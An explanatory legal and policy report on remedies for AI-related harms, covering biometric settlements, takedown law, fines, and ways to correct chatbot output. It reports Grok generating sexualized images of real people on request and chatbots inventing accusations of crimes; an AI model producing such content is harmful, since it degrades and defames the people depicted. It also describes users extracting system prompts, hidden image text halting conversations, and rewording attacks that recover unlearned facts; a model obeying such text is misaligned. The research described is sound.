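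The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) lists settlements under the Act of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. Facebook's users in Illinois received about $400 each for having their faces scanned to suggest photo tags, several times what the German court suggested for a leaked phone number. But the Act covers measuring a face or voice, not what an AI system later depicts someone doing. A company that clones an Illinois singer's voice may have taken a voiceprint, but one whose tool generates a fake nude can argue that it never measured anybody's face.

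### The Clearview settlement

Clearview AI copied photographs from public websites to build a search engine for faces, which police can use to identify a stranger from one picture. National Law Review's *First BIPA litigation class members receive equity Clearview AI* puts the database at more than 60 billion images. Several lawsuits against the company ended up before one federal judge in Illinois. If all of the state's roughly 13 million residents had won $1,000 each, Clearview would have owed them about $13 billion. The lawyers for the class valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, or roughly $17 per resident.

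The plaintiffs therefore settled for the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, about $51.75 million, which the people in the database would share if the company went public, merged or was sold. Until the end of September 2027, a court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

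Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* quotes a description of the class as including "virtually any individual whose face had been posted on the internet". If the class covered all 340 million people in the United States and the lawyers took a third of the money, the payments would be roughly as follows.

| Where the person lives | Shares | Payment if everyone claims | Payment if one person in 100 claims |
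| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | 10 | 47 cents | $47 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 5 | 24 cents | $24 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 1 | 5 cents | $5 |

These sums depend on Clearview keeping its value, and nobody will receive them under this agreement. A judge approved it in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the approval on 13 July 2026. Everyone who had accepted the terms on behalf of the class lived in one of the four favored states, so no one had negotiated for the people who would get a single share. All eight original class representatives had refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them. No court appears to have approved a new settlement since.

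The judges had no objection in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company. Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025) called this kind of deal a "future stakes settlement" and presented it as a response to companies that could not pay a judgment. The two people who challenged the Clearview deal argued that it made their compensation depend on the growth of the business they objected to. Their lawyers at the advocacy group Public Citizen said it required class members to endorse that business. A coalition of states complained that nothing in the agreement stopped Clearview from using people's faces, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

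The court replied that these claims were too speculative to justify insisting on an injunction, that an earlier settlement already barred Clearview from giving private companies access except in compliance with the Illinois Act, and that a trial might have bankrupted Clearview. This is a reasonable answer about what the class could have won, but the objectors seem right about dignity. A stake in Clearview is hardly redress in Radin's sense, because class members would earn more when Clearview sells more searches, which gives them a financial interest in the conduct they sued over.

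### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*: a false record nobody saw

In the United States, people may be unable to recover even a fixed sum if the false information about them stayed inside the company. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that checked people's names against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, comparing only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer in California ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, saw that his name matched one on the list, and refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. For a wilful violation of the credit reporting rules, federal law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,000 in total.

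In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most members of the class suing TransUnion had no right to be in federal court. Congress can create a right to damages, but only a person with a concrete injury can sue in federal court to enforce it. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to potential creditors, and the Court considered that injury similar enough to defamation to qualify. There was no evidence that TransUnion had sent anyone the alerts on the other 6,332 during the period in question, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

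A false statement that a language model could generate, but never has, is further from an injury than that letter. If a chatbot would accuse a nurse of killing a patient when asked about her, but nobody has asked, a federal court would almost certainly refuse her damages. It isn't clear that asking the chatbot herself would help, because TransUnion had mailed many class members information about their own alerts, and that alone did not give them a claim. Disclosure to the developer's own testers probably wouldn't count as publication, because the Court doubted that sharing the alerts within TransUnion did.

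The decision does not rule out every claim she might bring. The Court did not decide whether distress at learning of such a risk could be a concrete injury, and it accepted that a sufficiently imminent risk can justify an injunction even when it cannot justify damages. State courts also set their own rules about who may sue, although her defamation claim would still fail there unless someone else had read the statement. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the alerts in seven months, so the people whose alerts had not been sent faced a serious risk. That argument would be stronger for a celebrity, whom people ask chatbots about every day, than for the nurse.

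Nobody outside the postal company saw its guess about the Austrian who objected either, yet under the GDPR he could be compensated if he proved that his upset amounted to damage. How far this extends to AI models is unsettled. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board said later that year that this depends on the model. The dispute matters less once a system has produced an answer about someone, as ChatGPT did about Holmen. The developer has then processed his data, and he could claim for proven distress even if nobody else read the answer. Based on existing awards, a court might give someone in his position a few thousand euros, but this is a guess because no case is close enough to his.

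### Fines and deletion orders

Regulators can act without an injured claimant. Under the GDPR, they can punish a violation with a fine even if it harmed nobody. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete AI models built from wrongly obtained data. These measures rarely bring the injured person any money.

| Case | Money ordered | Who receives it | What the injured person gets |
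| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearview in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands | €95.7 million in fines and a penalty for non-compliance | The states, if Clearview ever pays | A right to deletion that Clearview may ignore |
| OpenAI in Italy | A €15 million fine, which a court annulled | Nobody | Nothing |
| Everalbum in the United States | None | Nobody | Deletion of some photographs, face data and models |
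| Rite Aid in the United States | None | Nobody | Deletion of stored images and the models built from them |

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for collecting Europeans' faces without a legal basis. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines add up to nearly half of what the class action lawyers thought Clearview was worth. None of these regulators appears to have collected anything. Clearview has no EU office where they could seize property, and it denies that the GDPR applies to it. Britain's regulator also fined it £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back.

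OpenAI escaped an Italian privacy fine because it has a European office. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation after a security fault in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the fault, for training on personal data without an established legal basis, and for shortcomings in its privacy notices and age checks. None of these breaches concerned false statements about people. The authority also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

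On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator, and Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Italian regulator should then have transferred the case to Ireland's. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, and expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI, so no such action remained in force after the annulment.

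Large fines in Ireland also tend to go unpaid for years. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites noyb's estimate that the Irish regulator had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on major companies by September 2025, with billions under appeal. noyb campaigns against that regulator, and fines under appeal may still be paid. Across Europe, only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

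The FTC's deletion orders can require a company to destroy data and the models built from it. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had switched on facial recognition by default for most users, used some of their photographs to develop technology that it sold to other businesses, and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those people's photographs, the facial data it had taken without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed from users' photographs. Deleting the models works like disgorgement, because the company loses what it gained from the photographs.

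The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, involved a more obvious injury to dignity. The FTC alleged that for years its stores had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and that the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers. It said employees followed customers, searched them, or accused them of theft in front of their families, and in one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed in December 2023 to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images and the models built from them. To get any money, the girl would have had to sue Rite Aid herself, and the company was in bankruptcy.

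Deletion is a reasonable remedy when the wrong is how a company obtained its data. It ends the company's use of a person's face, which a €100 payment does not do. Deletion would help Holmen less, because a model trained entirely on lawfully obtained text can still generate a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, and the FTC would then have no wrongly obtained data to trace.

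## Notice and takedown

Lawsuits, fines and deletion orders take months or years. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a social network usually wants it removed that day, and takedown can do that without a judge. It gives her no money and no public finding that anyone wronged her, but it stops her colleagues from seeing the picture on that network.

### From complaint to removal

A full takedown system works as follows:

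1. The person complaining sends a notice that identifies the material, explains why it is unlawful and gives her contact details.
2. The platform checks that the notice is complete, and sometimes whether it is correct.
3. The platform deletes the material or blocks access to it.
4. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the platform may have to put it back.
5. A platform that ignores a valid notice risks a fine or loses its protection from lawsuits.

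The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US statute, was the model for later notice-and-takedown systems. Under the DMCA, a platform that hosts a pirated film generally owes no damages if it removes the film promptly after a valid notice. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, covers every kind of illegal content, including defamation and invasions of privacy.

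The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is much narrower. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, and it gives the person shown a right to have platforms remove them. That person must send a signed, written request that says where the image is, states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and includes contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image.

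| | US copyright law (DMCA) | EU Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a notice can cover | Copyright infringement | Any illegal content | Intimate images published without consent |
| Time limit | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours | A timely decision, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Copies | Only what the notice identifies | No general duty to search | Known identical copies |
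| What the person who posted it can do | Send a counter-notice, which restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues | Receive reasons, then usually appeal to the platform or an outside body | Nothing under the Act |
| Penalty for false notices | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | Suspension for people who often send baseless notices | None in the Act |
| Cost of ignoring a valid notice | Loss of protection from copyright claims | Possible loss of protection from lawsuits, and fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Up to $53,088 per violation, payable to the government |

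The Take It Down Act borrows § 6851's definition of an intimate image, so Amani Al-Khatahtbeh probably could not use the Act against the Grok images that put her in a bikini or removed her hijab. In an EU country, she could send a notice about either image if that country's law made the image illegal.

### How platforms find copies

People often repost an image after a platform removes it. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts, within the same 48 hours, to remove identical copies they know of. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC says victims do not have to report each duplicate, and it recommends hashing to find copies.

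A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The simplest kind changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. One common method shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. To compare two pictures, the software counts the squares on which their codes differ. Resaving a picture at lower quality might change two or three squares, while two unrelated pictures differ on about 32. The platform picks a cut-off, perhaps ten, and treats any smaller difference as a match.

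If the platform sets a low cut-off for how much a match can differ from the original, it misses copies that someone has cropped, mirrored or covered with text, but if the cut-off is too high, it removes other people's pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) that people can easily edit an image and upload it past these filters. The Act does not oblige platforms to catch edited versions, because they are not identical copies.

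Hashing doesn't work at all on a new picture. If a boy who made a fake nude of a classmate runs the app again on the same holiday photograph, he gets an image with a different pose or background, and its hash isn't in any database. The classmate would have to find and report that image too.

Platforms can share codes that identify existing pictures without sharing the pictures themselves. StopNCII, a service for adults, computes the code on the victim's device and sends only the code to participating companies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of minors. The FTC asks platforms to consider contributing to both, but they don't have to.

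### What X did with 50 fake nudes

Li and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024, before the Act existed, to see whether platforms respond differently to a notice backed by a statute. They used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist, then used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures resembled nobody real. Ten new accounts on X each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The researchers then posed as the women pictured and reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibited.

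X removed all 25 images that researchers reported under copyright law, taking 20.3 hours on average and at most 25, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the three weeks the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 images they reported as non-consensual nudity and did nothing to the accounts. In a trial run, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. X left the other copy up, even when both were on the same account.

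The sample is effectively smaller than 50, because X handled the copyright reports in batches and took down every picture of a given woman within minutes. The posts averaged only about eight views, so X may have treated them as unimportant, but that was true of both groups. The copyright reports were longer and contained formal legal statements, which may have helped. But the law gives those statements their force, and 25 removals against none is a very large gap. The experiment covers one platform at one time, so its results may not hold for Facebook or TikTok.

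The copyright route also has serious drawbacks for a real victim. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so a woman may have a claim if someone made a deepfake from her selfie, but not if a friend took the photo. X also required copyright claimants to give their full name and street address and passed these on to the person who posted the image, which could be dangerous if that person is a violent former partner.

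*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examines the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. It reviews their forms and policies without testing them by posting images, so it could not measure removal rates. It finds that most of these companies leave a reported image visible while they decide what to do. It also criticizes systems that hide an image only from the person who reported it, which Al-Khatahtbeh says X did to her.

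### The Take It Down Act since May 2026

The biggest change since the X experiment is that a federal statute now covers reports of non-consensual nudity. Platforms have had to comply with its removal rules since 19 May 2026. Li, whom Hindi (2026) interviewed for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, thinks legal pressure is what makes platforms act, and that this part of the Act could work. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment under the new law.

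If X ignored 25 valid requests today and the FTC counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.3 million, which is very little for a company of that size. But the law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC will count violations. If every view of an image after the deadline were a separate violation, one picture with 10,000 views could bring a penalty of up to $531 million. A court would probably be reluctant to impose that much, but a platform's lawyers can't rule it out.

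Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. On the deadline, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report a platform that ignores a valid removal request or provides no way to make one. The next day, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because the companies seemed to offer no way to request removal.

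Since then the agency has mostly explained the law to the public. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act or published figures on compliance.

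Those figures may be hard to get. Harlan and colleagues note that the Act does not require platforms to report how many intimate images they handle. Independent researchers depend on the companies' cooperation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou say in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that X refused their request for data under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, so they collected public posts without X's permission.

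Even if platforms complied perfectly, they would often remove images too late to prevent most of the exposure. Li and colleagues cite research finding that online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours. The lead plaintiff in the class action against xAI says that Grok's picture of her stayed up for three days. If the Act had applied to the picture and she had reported it immediately, X could still have left it up for two days. She would also have had to find it herself. Li complains that the law still leaves victims to search for the images, document them, report them, and start again when they reappear on another site.

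Sites that specialize in this material may not respond to notices at all. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums where people share sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the Act in the spring of 2025, and about a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest such sites, shut down. The researchers used trends in other pornographic categories on the same forums to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. Actual activity stayed at or above that level on all three forums, and the researchers found no sign that the forums were taking images down.

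That study ended in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so it is evidence about the criminal ban and the shutdown. Activity on one of the forums had begun to rise before the House voted, so the law is very unlikely to have caused that rise. The results do suggest that many people who post sexual deepfakes move to another site, where a victim's notice to X doesn't apply.

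### False notices and lawful images

A platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to remove whatever people complain about. If it thinks refusing a doubtful request carries a 1% chance of a $53,088 penalty, the expected cost of refusing is about $531, which is more than almost any single post earns. Removing the post costs almost nothing. The Act protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

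The legal scholar Jess Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images posted without consent are a serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". People who work with victims share some of these concerns. According to Harlan and colleagues, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for image abuse, considers the law "highly susceptible to abuse" because it lacks safeguards against false complaints.

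Adult performers are especially vulnerable to false removal requests. A stalker could pose as a performer or her agent and report her lawful videos, and the Act gives her no way to object. News images are also at risk because the Act exempts matters of public concern from its criminal provisions but not from its removal provisions. Someone claiming to be the victim could therefore ask a social network to delete a photograph of soldiers abusing a naked prisoner, even though posting it was no crime.

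The best evidence on mistaken notices comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) randomly sampled more than 1,800 of the roughly 108 million requests that an archive had collected over six months, nearly all of them to Google's web search. About 4 percent targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question, which would come to roughly 4.5 million mistaken requests in the archive. Another 28 percent or so raised other doubts, such as whether the use was fair. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, about 70 percent were questionable. One person sent more than half of that sample, but the questionable share was still over a third without that person's notices.

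Those percentages are weak evidence of how often people will misuse the Take It Down Act. Most of the web search notices came from automated systems that match titles and keywords by the million for large copyright owners. A woman reporting a fake nude of herself usually knows whether it shows her and whether she agreed to it. The image search sample, whose results are less reassuring, is a closer comparison because individuals and small businesses sent more of the notices.

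Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that leaving out a counter-notice procedure protects victims. Under copyright rules, a boy could object that his classmate had agreed to the picture, and the picture would go back up within about two weeks unless she sued him. Urban and colleagues found that people rarely use counter-notices, so adopting the copyright procedure might not help performers much. An appeal to a human reviewer while the image stays offline would be fairer to both sides. The EU system can work roughly like this, and Congress could add such an appeal without weakening the 48-hour rule.

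Platforms could delete lawful posts long before the Act, and Section 230 protected them when they did so in good faith. The Act mainly changes their incentive to delete. Free-speech groups do not object to everything the FTC is doing under the Act. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the security news site CyberScoop that requiring clear and simple reporting options matches civil society groups' best practices.

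The objection is stronger when notices cover more than nudity, because parody and political speech often use a person's face or voice. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised First Amendment concerns about a bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal, though they expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote.

### When the system makes the harm afresh

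Takedown requires an item at a known address. That was a reasonable requirement when someone who wanted to make a sexual deepfake had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. Fontana and colleagues describe how Grok reduced this to one step on X. A user replied to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok posted the picture publicly in reply. The victim can report that post, but another user can request a new picture a minute later.

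The researchers sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, weeks after the scandal broke. They could analyse about 50,000 in which Grok generated an image. In about 3 percent of those, or roughly 1,500, Grok complied with a request for a sexualized image of a real person. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

Fewer than half of the 1,500 conversations included a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. Many users asked for a bunny suit, a transparent dress or a different pose. The Take It Down Act would not cover some of the resulting pictures, no matter how quickly the victim complained. Fontana and colleagues want platforms to check images before posting them and to judge the whole conversation, because a request to shorten a skirt may look harmless without the photograph it refers to.

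A nudify app that gives the image only to the user who requested it fits the Act even less well. In its letters, the FTC treated such tools as covered platforms but said it had not formally found that the companies had broken the law. Harlan and colleagues think the Act leaves the duties of companies that build these tools unclear. Even if a court agreed with the FTC, a removal form would do little for a teenager who doesn't know that a classmate has used the app on a photo of her. She can't say where the image is, and by the time she learns about it, it is probably on many phones.

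A woman could ask the company behind a nudification app never to generate sexual images of her. To recognize her, the app would have to scan the face in every photograph that anyone uploaded, and Illinois requires written consent for such scans. Refusing to undress anybody would be simpler and more private. It requires no notice and protects people who have never heard of the app. Minnesota's ban on tools that make such images takes this approach, though Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, calls it "ridiculously overbroad".

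A blanket ban on a type of claim would not work for hallucinations, because a chatbot that never described anyone as a convicted criminal would be useless for much of history and news. Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, proposes instead that once someone notifies a developer that its system is generating a particular false and damaging claim about her, the developer should have to take reasonable steps to block that claim. If it does nothing and the system repeats the falsehood, she can use her notice to show that the developer knew.

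Robby Starbuck and James Keene already rely on their complaints to Google as notice. A nurse whom a chatbot accuses of killing a patient could give notice by writing to the developer, though she would still need to show that somebody else read the accusation. The developer would be liable only for mistakes it had a chance to fix.

The main difficulty is deciding what to block when the false claims keep changing, as they did in Starbuck's case. A filter for the exact words of one accusation misses a paraphrase, and a filter for "rape" near his name would not have caught the story about the shooting. Blocking everything about him would stop the false claims, but it would also block true information about him and about other people with the same name.

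The developer also has to decide whether a complaint is true. A reviewer handling a complaint about an intimate image can at least look at the image. But a politician convicted of bribery can falsely claim that a chatbot made up his conviction, and the developer might find it cheaper to block the subject than to investigate. A federal appeals court worried about this incentive in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), when it held that Section 230 protects a service even after someone has notified it of a defamatory post. Some complaints are easy to check, especially when the system has cited a newspaper article that doesn't exist, but others would require the developer to investigate disputed local events it knows nothing about.

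Wrongly blocking a chatbot's answer does less damage than deleting a person's post, because it doesn't silence a human author and the information remains available elsewhere. If a chatbot is wrongly blocked from mentioning a politician's conviction, for example, the newspaper reports of it stay online. This makes Volokh's proposal easier to defend than a similar duty for social networks. The damage would be greater if people relied on chatbots instead of newspapers.

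The nurse also has no good way to check that a block works. She can ask the chatbot about herself twenty times and get a harmless answer each time, while a hospital that words the question differently still reads the accusation. Without a penalty, the developer may not respond to her notice, just as Google didn't respond to notices from the publishers who later sued it in Munich. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download can't add a filter to the copies running on other people's computers. And a block affects only future answers, so any hospital that has already read that she killed a patient will go on believing it unless someone tells it otherwise.

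## Correcting the model and correcting the audience

Changing the chatbot would protect the nurse when the next hospital asks it about her, while a message to past readers might restore her standing with those who already think she killed someone. Engineers have mostly worked on changing systems, and defamation law has mostly focused on readers.

### Ways to change what a system produces

A developer can intervene at several depths, from a check on the finished answer to a complete rebuild of the model.

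| Method | What the developer changes | Cost of handling one complaint | What else it can break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter | A list of words or names that software checks before the user sees an answer | Minutes of work | True statements about the person, and anything about people with the same name |
| Fixing the source | The web pages that the system reads before it answers | Low, but somebody else usually owns the page | Very little |
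| Added instruction | Hidden text that the model receives before each question | Low for one name, higher as the list grows | Answers on related subjects |
| Model editing | A small part of the model itself | A short computation | Other facts, especially after many edits |
| Unlearning | Much of the model, through further training | A training run and new tests | Related knowledge and general ability |
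| Retraining | The whole model | Potentially more than $100 million | Nothing in particular, but the developer has to test everything again |

### Blocking a name

ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) recounts that Hood threatened to sue, and that OpenAI resolved the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. By late 2024, users had found a handful of names that stopped ChatGPT, including Hood's and that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal. When one of these names came up, a filter outside the model cut off the answer and ended the conversation with an error message.

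The block kept ChatGPT's users from seeing the bribery story, but also from seeing anything else about Hood, including the fact that he was the whistleblower. Ars Technica found that the names didn't trigger the block in the service OpenAI sells to software companies, so a product built on the same model could still have repeated the story. A filter that matches names would also presumably miss an answer that identifies someone only by his job and town.

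The block also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Hundreds or thousands of people share one of the blocked names, David Mayer. A teacher with a David Mayer in her class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer, showed that someone could stop another user's conversation without explanation by hiding the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted that block.

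Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, was also on the list, although he had never complained. In an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), he writes that OpenAI had apparently spot-checked the names of a few professors and disliked the results. The company told him that the filter was a patch from early 2023 that covered a tiny number of names, and that it planned to build something more refined. Zittrain wants developers to keep a public record of such interventions. When a company blocks a person's name without asking her, she loses some control over how she appears to others, which is the same kind of injury the filter was supposed to prevent.

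Even suing OpenAI did not guarantee that a person's name would be blocked. Mark Walters had a defamation case pending against the company at the time, and he was not on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the filter as a way to avoid nuisance threats, and it probably worked well for that purpose.

### Better sources and added instructions

OpenAI dealt with the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen without blocking his name. It told Euronews (2025) that online search had since made ChatGPT more accurate. A system that retrieves web pages about a person before answering depends less on guesswork.

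This works only when the system searches. According to noyb, ChatGPT searches when a user asks who someone is, but it might draft a reference for a named colleague without searching. Even when a system searches, it can still invent claims. The pages that Google's AI Overviews cited about Wolf River Electric never mentioned a lawsuit against it, so correcting them would not have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies using these systems be able to trace every statement about a person to a source, or mark it as unsupported. Such a check could have caught the Wolf River error before any customer read it.

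A developer can also add a line to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Zittrain notes that determined users sometimes extract these instructions. If the line tells the model never to describe a certain nurse as a killer, those users would learn of the accusation.

Instructions also seem to work less well as more are added. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small open model facts about 200 fictitious authors and then tried to make it behave as though it had never learned about some of them. Two of their six methods changed only what the model received with each question. One added examples that included a wrong answer to the question, and the other added a numerical cue optimized in advance. As the number of authors to forget rose from two to 20, measured forgetting fell almost to zero under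 both methods. Neither method is quite the same as a sentence in a system prompt, but a developer with thousands of complaints should expect a similar problem.

### Editing a stored association

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. In the usual form of model editing, researchers find where in the network a person's name most strongly affects the answer, then change the weights there so that the name leads to a different fact. This avoids retraining the model.

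Early papers on model editing reported that about 96 percent of edits succeeded. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that Llama 2, an open model, had answered wrongly, and found an average success rate of 38.5 percent. Earlier researchers had fed the model the right answer piece by piece as it wrote, and cut off its output where the right answer ended. Without that help, some edited models gave the right answer and then added false information. ROME, a widely used method, corrected 59 percent of answers when the question kept its original wording and 41 percent when the researchers rephrased it. After 1,000 edits in a row, success across the methods fell to about 10 percent.

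An accusation is especially hard to edit out of a model because the correction is usually a denial. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models with denials, such as that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is not English, and then asked what her mother tongue was. An edited Llama 3 model gave the denied answer 76 to 86 percent of the time on one standard set of facts, depending on the method, and 34 to 56 percent of the time on another. The edits seem to have linked the name to the word regardless of the "not".

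A developer that edited its model with "Holmen is not a murderer" might therefore strengthen the connection between his name and murder. Replacing the false claim with a true one would be safer, but a private person accused of an invented crime may have no true claim to substitute. Both studies used open models far smaller than the leading commercial models, and the commercial models may respond better to editing.

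### Unlearning and retraining

Machine unlearning means training a model further so that it loses particular information. Researchers can reward it for refusing to answer, or train it to make a certain passage less likely. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested several such methods on facts about 200 famous people. Training the model to refuse cut the probability of the unwanted answer by 58 percent on direct questions, 34 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions, and only 5 percent on multiple-choice questions.

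Their own solution redirects one concept to another, so that a question about the novelist Stephen King, for example, produces facts about Donald Trump. This may work well for keeping dangerous knowledge from a user, but it would be terrible for protecting someone's reputation, because the model would attribute another person's life to her.

Gupta and colleagues also tested four unlearning methods that change the model itself. Several scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. The researchers then used a second model to reword each question repeatedly to draw out the unlearned facts. This succeeded 73 to 84 percent of the time, not much lower than the 87.5 percent for a model that had undergone no unlearning. These figures are rough because the automated judge that scored the attempts agreed with a human check in only seven cases out of ten.

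They matter less for the nurse than for someone trying to remove instructions for a weapon, because a hospital manager won't work for hours to force an accusation out of a chatbot. When Gupta and colleagues simply asked their questions in seven other languages, only about 3 percent of the answers leaked the information. That is encouraging, although *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which rephrased and translated questions did recover what a model had supposedly lost.

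A larger difficulty is that these researchers removed facts that a model had learned from text. No newspaper reported that Holmen killed his children. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is something new the model generates, not an error reproduced from its training data. A developer can train its model not to give that answer, but there is no source passage to find and remove.

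Cost also limits retraining. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so no company will retrain a model for one person's sake. But developers regularly train new models, and can leave a person's data out of the next one. The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes OpenAI's response to a Dutch complainant. The company explained that its training data has no index by person, so it could search for something specific, such as an email address, but not for everything about an individual. It searched for his address, found nothing, and promised to filter his verified data out of future training.

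Chatbots tend to invent biographies when they have too little information about someone, so removing accurate data about the victim of a hallucination, such as a nurse's employment history, might make another false story more likely. noyb has a better argument for deleting the false answer itself. By default, OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations, so an invented murder could end up in a later model's training data.

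### The Holmen complaint and the right to rectification

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a company correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. In its complaint for Holmen, noyb (2025) didn't cite that right and relied only on the general duty of accuracy in Article 5. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". The original conversation, with its story of two dead boys whose age gap was close to that of his real sons, was still stored when noyb filed.

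noyb wanted Norway's regulator to decide the case. It therefore complained only about OpenAI's American company, and argued that the Dublin subsidiary was probably "just a pro forma office" meant to bring OpenAI under a lenient Irish regulator. The tactic failed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it. Its earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, also went to Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that one still pending in late 2025, more than a year and a half after it began.

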